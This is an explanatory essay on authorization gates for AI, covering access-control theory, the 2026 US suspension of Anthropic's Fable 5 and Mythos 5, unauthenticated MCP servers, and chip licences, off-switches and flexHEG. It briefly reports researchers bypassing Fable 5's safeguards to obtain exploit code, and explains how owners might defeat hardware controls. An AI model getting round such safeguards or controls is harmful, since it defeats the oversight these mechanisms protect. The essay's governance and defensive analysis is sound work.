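# Building authorization gates before dangerous AI capabilities exist

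## What is an authorization gate, and why build one early?

An authorization gate is a technical check that a request must pass before a computer system will perform a given action. The iPhone has one for running software. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all code that runs on the phone must have a digital signature made with an Apple-issued certificate. Code without such a signature does not run, even if the phone's owner wants it to.

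Authorization gates for AI sit in three places. A gate on a chip disables or limits the processor unless the chip holds a valid permission. A gate at a model's API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers) controls which abilities each customer can use. Companies use this gate for trusted access, which restricts the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. AI agents are models that can send email, run code or change files through other software, and a gate on an agent's tools checks each action the agent tries to take.

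Some proposals would build the gate before the capability it is meant to control exists. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends building such mechanisms into every data-centre AI chip that falls under US export controls, and adds that they could go unused at first. Whether this order makes sense depends on what a gate consists of and how gates fail.

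### Who is asking, and what they may do

An authorization gate decides what a requester may do. Authentication, which a login screen performs, verifies who the requester is. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a manual for US federal agencies, makes the same distinction. On the iPhone, for example, Apple authenticates developers by verifying their real-world identity before issuing a certificate, but an identified company's app may still not be allowed to run. An app that a business writes for its own staff works only on devices the business has authorized, and at the first launch the phone must also receive confirmation from Apple that the app may run.

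Verifying identity settles even less when the caller is an AI agent. The user who asked for something, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties. A valid credential proves which agent is calling, but not whether the user delegated this particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a decision at every tool call, whereas many systems grant broad trust only at the start.

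### What any gate consists of

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard checks whether something he knows matches something the visitor has.

That example has four parts. The enforcement point is where the decision takes effect. On the iPhone, this is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what may run. The policy is the rule, here that code needs a valid signature. The evidence is what the requester presents, here the signature and the certificate that traces the app to a developer Apple has identified. The key holder is the person or body that can open, close or change the gate, which for the iPhone is Apple. Hu and colleagues divide the system similarly, into points that enforce a decision,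 compute it, fetch the facts it needs and let someone administer the rules.

A permission also has a scope, which is the set of actions and resources it covers. The staff app above has a narrow scope, limited to this company's software on this company's devices.

Each part can change independently of the others. Apple requires all apps to come from its App Store outside the European Union but not inside it, so the policy differs even though the phones and the signature check are the same. The key can also pass to a new holder, or several bodies can share it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend two separately held keys where feasible, so that nobody can open the gate by deceiving or bribing one person. Their example is a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

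### Tests of a sound gate

The classic tests come from a problem at the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main worry was users with legitimate accounts rather than outsiders. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that the hard case was a malicious user who writes a program to take over the operating system, the software meant to keep users apart.

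The panel's answer was the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the conditions themselves.
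- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson checked a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system also failed the tampering requirement, since several test teams had already broken in.

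Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles restate part of this. They call for a simple mechanism that checks every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Two of the other principles are also important for gates on AI. Least privilege gives each user or program only the authority its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it.

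The case for fail-safe defaults is that designers hear about far more of a gate's mistakes. When a gate lists permitted requests, as the iPhone's signature check does, an error tends to turn away a legitimate user, who complains. When a gate instead blocks whatever it recognizes as dangerous, an error tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of their eight principles as an absolute rule, but they saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look at the design again.

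Even a well-designed gate may be too weak to stop some people. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible combinations, which may be enough against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer trying a million a second exhausts them in under half a second. A gate is binding if it still controls what happens when someone has a strong reason to get past it. The same gate can therefore be binding against one person but not another, and it can stop being binding even if no one changes it. CNAS has a similar reservation about today's chips. Many of the security features it wants to use are already on the market, but their makers typically did not design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

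### Four ways to fail

A gate is broken when its mechanism fails, either because the check allows a request that the policy forbids or because someone disables the check from outside. GCOS III is an example.

A gate can also work perfectly and still not prevent what it was built to prevent, because people can go around it. If an iPhone's signature check blocks an app, the user may find the same service on a website or buy a different phone.

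A gate's owner can also switch it off. Employers can bar staff from approving apps by unknown developers on company iPhones. Suppose the staff complain, work slows down, and the IT department lifts the restriction. The people in charge removed the gate without any attack because they decided it was more trouble than it was worth, and they may have been right.

The last failure is that nobody switches the gate on. The same employer might own phones with the restriction available in the settings but never select it. This is an obvious risk for gates built before they are needed, because they are designed to be inactive at first.

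Anderson's conditions protect a gate against being broken, and against being bypassed within a single system. They don't prevent bypasses outside the system or stop an owner from leaving the gate open. Those problems depend on incentives, so designing the mechanism more carefully won't fix them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to act is known in the study of technology as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

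A technology's harms stay hidden at first because they appear only once people deploy it widely and adjust their behaviour to it. By then, the technology is harder to control because a group of people has developed an interest in keeping things as they are. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

He still thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping a range of technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. He also wanted decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. An early gate is meant to lower that cost. Building it takes work now so that a later correction means changing a rule, when it might otherwise mean rebuilding the system.

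Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts civil nuclear power and aviation as successes, although nobody could fully calculate their risks beforehand. Engineers built redundant layers of safety into the equipment, procedures and training, and the danger lay in a limited number of facilities or highly standardized machines run by technically competent operators. The article's hard cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. The risks of AI are poorly understood, but a few points in its supply offer unusually good means of control, as with nuclear power. CNAS observes that a small number of allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips.

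### Building before the capability exists

The first reason to build a gate early is that retrofitting one, or adding it after the system or capability is already in use, goes badly. Anderson's panel thought there was "little chance" of making a system secure that way. The designers of the operating systems it examined had assumed a benign environment and built controls to catch accidents. Those systems followed no unified set of security principles, so nobody could say where all the checks belonged or whether a patch had covered every path. Every known attempt by a test team to penetrate such a system had succeeded.

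This was a panel's judgement about the computers of 1972, and even then it did not apply to every system. The panel accepted that engineers could put a secure query system on an existing machine, provided that users could only send queries and that everyone who built and maintained it was trustworthy. It thought that securing a machine on which users could run any program they liked was out of reach. If the same pattern holds for AI, retrofitting should be hardest for the most general systems, whose future abilities are also the hardest to list.

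The other reason to build the gate early is that it takes time. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to give chips adequate hardware security. A government that waited for proof of danger before ordering this work would have no gate during that time. It would also have to impose the gate on firms and customers who had already built their businesses around not having one.

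The strongest argument against building early comes from the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody can write the policy without knowing what the dangerous capability looks like, so the gate may end up guarding the wrong thing. Policies are hard to write even for known risks. Hu and colleagues warn that rules in ordinary language are often too ambiguous to turn into a form that machines can enforce. Honest users also face delays and refusals from the first day, for a benefit that may never come. Saltzer and Schroeder thought ease of use was essential because people have to apply protections correctly as a matter of routine.

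Building a gate early also gives the key holder a power that no present danger justifies. Apple's control over iPhone software is a small example of how far such power can reach. A company that writes an app for its own employees to use on its own phones still needs Apple's approval. Gates also become entrenched, because whoever comes to rely on holding the key will have reasons to keep it.

Supporters of building early respond to the worry about guarding the wrong thing by pointing out that the enforcement point and the policy are separate. CNAS imagines governments deploying new export rules to chips through a software update, so the hardware can come first and the rule can wait until people know more. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to choose where to put the enforcement point, and a gate in the most advanced chips will not stop a dangerous capability that turns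 out to run on ordinary ones. Leaving the policy open also makes the worry about power worse, because the gate is no longer limited to one narrow use and can later enforce any rule its holder writes.

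## What does it cost to wait until the capability exists?

If no suitable gate exists when a government wants to restrict a capability, the government has to leave the capability unrestricted or use a cruder control. In June 2026 the US government used a cruder control on two AI models, which led to a worldwide shutdown.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called blocking classifiers, that stop requests they flag as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

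Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

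The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described this as the recall of a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

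Some of those who lost access were plainly not the target. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a San Jose company that builds legal software on Anthropic's models and employs developers in Canada. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's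 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access.

Most of a gate already existed on 12 June. Anthropic's servers could refuse any request, which gave the order an enforcement point, and Lutnick's letter supplied the policy. The gate lacked evidence, because requests included nothing to show the sender's nationality. Anthropic could therefore comply only by refusing all users.

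### Would a nationality check have helped?

With a finer gate, such as a working nationality check, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in the United States and cut off everyone else. But that check would have been harder to build than it sounds.

Anthropic was already introducing an identity check. It had published the new policy on 8 June, the day before the models came out, to take effect on 8 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. The procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. This establishes who someone is but does not necessarily establish their nationality, because Persona accepts driver's licences, which foreigners can also hold.

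A passport shows citizenship, but a check that matched the order would also have had to establish immigration status and current location. US export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, so a French citizen with a green card could have kept access. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so an American travelling abroad might have needed a licence.

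Business customers are even harder to verify. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the new verification terms apply only to consumer accounts, not to enterprise plans or the developer platform. Requests on that platform come from other companies' software, and Anthropic may never deal with the people behind them, so each customer would have had to check its own users and report the results. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

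All this would have burdened users in ordinary times. Millions of people would have had to show identity documents to use a chatbot before any government required it, and some would have failed the check because of an expired card or a blurry photo. When the order came, even a perfect check would have shut out the Canadian developers, the British testers and Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control reaching those researchers could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem.

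Foreign customers would have had the same reason to look for other suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former US under secretary of commerce for export administration, writes that strict American controls on technologies such as night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives.

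Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, doubts that the restriction was about nationality. He told Scientific American, in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, that the administration used export controls as a legal tool but wanted to block everyone, including Americans. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave some support to this view when he said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. If Swire is right, a nationality check would have let Anthropic comply with the export controls while defeating their purpose, and the government would probably have looked for another way to take Fable 5 offline.

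The way access returned also shows that a nationality check would have been the wrong gate to build in preparation for the order. Mythos 5 returned first, for a list of organizations, and the government waived the nationality rule for their foreign staff. Anthropic already had a gate that could sort customers by organization, because it limited Mythos 5 to named partners. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier that sorts requests by content, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

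A finer gate would have helped only if it restricted the right access, and on 9 June it was not obvious which access that was. A nationality check might even have prolonged the restrictions, because a ban on foreigners alone would have had fewer opponents in Washington. The shutdown also hit American companies, which complained loudly.

### Was there a basis for the order?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore describes the letters as an existing tool, but calls this order's breadth unprecedented.

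Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground had previously supported a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

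The central legal question is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. A user abroad receives text, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

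The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If a rival could copy the stronger model's abilities with enough answers, then giving it access would start to look like transferring the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this because the export rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

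Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop such answers. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious Amazon's finding was.

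Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the restrictions. Sacks said publicly that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

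Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The letter had over 40 signatures when Axios covered it in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) and more than 100 when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's motives were in question because of its hostility to Anthropic. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

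The critics have the stronger case on Fable 5, since nobody in government published a test that contradicted theirs. But Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that reports of such abilities gave the claim of a military-intelligence risk "a factual basis in public record". This evidence is a reason to keep Mythos 5 limited to vetted users, as it already was, but a weak reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

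Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify pulling a model. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the shutdown. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. A scale like this needs no new hardware or software, so it would probably have been the easiest thing to prepare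 early.

Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 a week later.

### Chips sold before the gate arrives

Anthropic could change its safeguards within two weeks because the model runs on servers that the company or its cloud partners operate. But once a manufacturer sells a chip, the buyer has it, so each month of delay adds to the number of chips without a gate.

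If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every d months, and all new chips have a gate starting L months from now, the ungated stock will grow to 2^(L/d) times today's total stock and then stop growing. With a doubling time of 10 months, a 6-month delay leaves 1.5 times today's stock ungated, and a 12-month delay leaves 2.3 times.

The research group Epoch AI publishes more recent growth figures. Its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new computing capacity was doubling every 9 months, but that figure describes the computing power sold each quarter, and the formula uses the growth of the total. In November, Epoch put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, a doubling time of 12/log₂(2.6), or 8.7 months. Growth had been faster in 2025, when the total stock tripled, according to an estimate in Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

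The table gives the ungated stock as a multiple of today's.

| Growth assumption | Doubling time | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 10 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Computing capacity, November 2026 | 8.7 months | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Total stock during 2025 | 7.6 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, November 2026 | 5.5 months | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |

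The last row uses another of Epoch's November estimates, that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power. For concerns about large numbers of agents running on uncontrolled hardware, this row is the relevant one, and the effect of a year's delay is almost twice as large as when measured by raw computing power.

CNAS estimates that developing adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. If the stock grows 2.6 times a year, the ungated stock would be 4.2 times today's total after 18 months and about 46 times after four years. The four-year figure assumes that growth continues at the same pace, which is doubtful. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, although they are not statistically significant.

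The ungated chips' share of the world's computing power shrinks as gated chips arrive. At the same growth rate, it would be 38% one year after the gate's introduction, 15% after two years and 6% after three. Ungated chips therefore become less and less adequate for someone who needs a large share of the world's computing power to keep up with the leading developers. But if a dangerous capability needs only a fixed amount of computing power, the old chips remain sufficient for as long as they work.

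Retirement therefore helps, but slowly, and it barely changes the peak. Epoch's figures come from sales, so they include chips that no longer run, but the stock is growing so fast that chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of the total. Retirement mainly affects the period after the peak, when the ungated stock begins to fall.

Even then, most of the fall in ungated computing power comes late, because most of the ungated chips are nearly new when the gate arrives. If every chip runs for exactly five years and computing power grows 2.6 times a year, about 62% of the ungated computing power will have been sold in the final year before the gate. Three years after the gate arrives, about 86% of the ungated computing power is still running, and after four years 62% is. The ungated total reaches zero only after five years, and only if owners scrap their old chips instead of selling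 them to someone who keeps using them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips take time to get from the factory into a working data centre. Ungated chips therefore keep coming online after the factories have switched to gated ones. If installation takes two months, installed ungated computing power peaks about 17% higher than the formula gives for the date of the switch.

The formula also assumes that every new chip will carry the gate, but a US rule would not bind Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips equalled about 530,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, up from 180,000 the year before. That estimate is uncertain, because the US Commerce Department counted only a quarter as many Huawei chips for 2025. Huawei's output is also small by world standards. Google's chip partner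 Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Still, with Huawei outside the rule, the stock of ungated chips would not entirely stop growing.

A software update could reduce the problem if manufacturers can use it to add a gate to chips they have already sold. That depends on what the hardware allows, and an owner who doesn't want the gate has a strong reason to refuse the update.

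### A protocol that got authorization later

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a software example of the effects of a much shorter delay. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A developer wraps a tool, such as a database or an email account, in a program called an MCP server. An agent can then get a list of the server's tools and call them.

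The first specification left out authentication and authorization, so developers who wanted either had to add their own. Omitting them was reasonable for a server running on the user's own laptop, where the operating system already controls who can start programs, but riskier for a server that strangers could reach over the internet.

The specification had no authorization rules until 26 March 2025, four months after the release. The new rules built on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account on another service without sharing a password. Authorization remained optional. A June 2025 revision required an agent's software to state which server a permission is meant for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to reuse the permission elsewhere.

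In July 2025 the security company Knostic reported finding 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 revealed their list of tools without authenticating the caller. The same month another security company, Trend Micro, reported 492 exposed servers that used neither caller authentication nor encryption.

These scans are weak evidence about MCP servers in general, because they looked for exposed servers and would have missed those on laptops or inside company networks. A server that shows its list of tools to anyone may still require a password to run one. But all 119 servers checked showed their lists to anyone, when the official authorization rules were already more than three months old.

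The four-month delay probably explains only part of this. Many developers had built servers from examples without authorization, and those servers kept working after March, so nothing forced anyone to change them. Developers could also leave it out of new servers, because the rules were optional. If the first specification had required authorization for any server reachable over the internet, developers would have had to do extra work to leave it out rather than to add it. No one could add it to every server at once, because each server belonged to whoever had set it up.

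## How can a chip carry a gate?

Chip manufacturers have more control over the chips they have sold than MCP's designers had over other people's servers, because many AI chips run low-level code only if the manufacturer has signed it. But an owner can disconnect a chip from the internet and keep it in a locked building, so a gate on the chip has to work without a live connection to the key holder.

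### The building blocks

The gate starts with a private key fixed in the chip. In public-key cryptography, each private key has a matching public key. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia fuses private keys into the H100, a widely used AI chip, during production. As long as the private key stays inside the chip, a valid signature shows that the message came from that chip.

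The chip also uses signed firmware. Firmware is a device's lowest-level code, which runs beneath the software its users install. Each time the chip powers on, it checks the firmware's signature against the manufacturer's public key, and it does not start if the check fails. The manufacturer can therefore add a gate through a firmware update, and the owner cannot remove the gate by writing different firmware.

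Attestation lets a regulator confirm that the gate is in place without visiting the data centre. The chip produces a short report on itself, including which firmware it runs, and signs it with its private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of every chip's public key, which the regulator can use to check the report.

The last block is a counter that can only increase. It stores the oldest firmware version the chip may run, using something like a row of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but not restore. Without the counter, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the gate existed, since the manufacturer signed that too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests including the counter's value in the attestation report, so that a regulator can confirm that the old firmware no longer works.

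Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already checks its firmware and blocks old versions. Much of what a gate needs is therefore already in data centres, although Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to restrict the chip's owner.

### An offline licence from issue to expiry

An offline licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip checks by itself. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the scheme into three parts: the licence, a meter that measures how much the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie's firmware design is a minimal version, which works as follows:

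1. The owner sends the regulator the ID numbers of its chips. If the data centre has no internet connection, someone can copy the numbers out and email them.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may use the chips. If so, it writes a small file for each chip with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), and signs the file with its private key.
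3. The owner loads the file into the chip's memory. When the chip starts, it accepts the licence only if the ID matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is plausible and the signature fits the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
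5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Until it finds one, it does no computing and returns an error message asking for a licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, that is 500,000 seconds of use, or just under six days.

Clock cycles are a crude measure because they show how long a chip has run but not what it computed. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list finer measures that a later version could use, including energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data sent to other chips. A gate could also slow a chip instead of turning it off. Ansari describes a proposal by researchers at RAND, a US research organization, in which a chip without a licence drops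 to 1% of its normal performance.

The regulator doesn't have to send a stop command, because the chip shuts down when its licence expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop signal. An owner who blocks the regulator's messages to a licensed chip also blocks the licence renewal, so the chip still shuts down.

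This makes the switch slow. After a regulator decides to stop a chip, it keeps running until its allowance ends, or longer if the owner has saved up licences. To prevent such saving, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

Short licences would make the switch faster, but they may not fit on existing hardware. The safest place to record used licences is the fuse memory, where Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits allow one licence every 18 days over a five-year life. Weekly licences would need 260 bits. Alternatively, the chip could issue a request containing a new random number each time it starts, and the regulator would sign and return the request. This requires no permanent record but makes the system more complex.

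For honest owners, the scheme would mainly mean paperwork, most of which they could automate. They would also lose the unused part of a licence whenever a chip lost power. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have. It shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary business, but a company that evades Intel's check saves only a fee, and a smuggler or a government might have a much stronger motive.

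Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and thought the work was probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021. In the best case, new and already sold chips could have the gate within a year. Governments could require owners to install the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. If that worked, it would add a gate to many of the chips sold while a hardware gate is in development. But Petrie made these estimates in 2024 without access to the chips' internal designs. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms that need research and development.

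### A switch built into the circuit

A firmware gate makes its decision in one place, so a single successful attack on that place defeats it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the decision across the chip. Designers would add thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and give each one a simple but essential job, such as routing data left or right. A block without current authorization stops doing its job, and the chip's results become useless.

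Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer through the chip's owner. The authorizer returns a licence signed for that number alone. If the signature is valid, the block raises its usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a chip without licences cannot work.

The embedded design would require an attacker to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas one successful attack is usually enough to get past a computer system's defenses. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

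Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary, but blocks four times as large would still take up only 2% of the chip. The harder problem is persuading chip designers to add the blocks, because they complicate the chip's layout and a flaw in them could lock out legitimate users. The blocks also need to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline to prevent leaks.

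| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | One routine in the signed firmware | Thousands of separate circuits |
| Chips already sold | An update can add it | Impossible to add |
| Earliest use | About a year, in the best case | Several years |
| What prevents reuse of a licence | A permanent record of used licences | A new random number for each licence |
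| Space on the chip | None | About 0.5% for 10,000 blocks |
| Main weakness | One point of failure | Needs a new chip design |

Firmware and hardware switches could share a licensing office, and Petrie's 2024 plan was to start with firmware and move to hardware later. A regulator would then have its procedures and legal powers in place before the stronger hardware switch was available.

Both designs depend on cryptography that may not last as long as the chips. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A manufacturer can change the method that a firmware gate uses to check licences, but not a method wired into the circuit. Petrie's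 embedded design allows for this by mixing several kinds of block in the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that compare long secret codes without cryptography. That variety seems worth the extra design work for a gate that may sit unused for years.

### Fixing the mechanism and leaving the rules open

An offline licence can control whether a chip runs, but not what computations it runs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for a more general gate whose rules governments or other parties could write later. The proposal addresses the objection that nobody can design a gate for a danger they do not yet understand.

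A flexHEG device puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and, if the designers choose, destroys the chip. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can set it off remotely.

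The simplest use of a guarantee processor is to prove a claim without enforcing any rule. Suppose a government wants to know whether a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing. Each guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for the work its chip contributed, and the system adds up the receipts. The government learns only that the total is below the limit, so the developer's data and methods stay private.

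If the processor can count the computing that goes into a model, it can also block any operation that would take the total over a set limit. Later updates could change the limit or replace it with a required safety test during training. The device accepts an update only with signatures from the parties authorized to approve it, which could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of states. To stop owners from avoiding new rules, the device could stop working or allow only a basic set of uses if they don't install an update every three months, for example.

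Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could trust such a device. In one option, two blocs would each build their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if the results differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. They suggest that this might raise the security hardware's share of costs from 5% to 10%.

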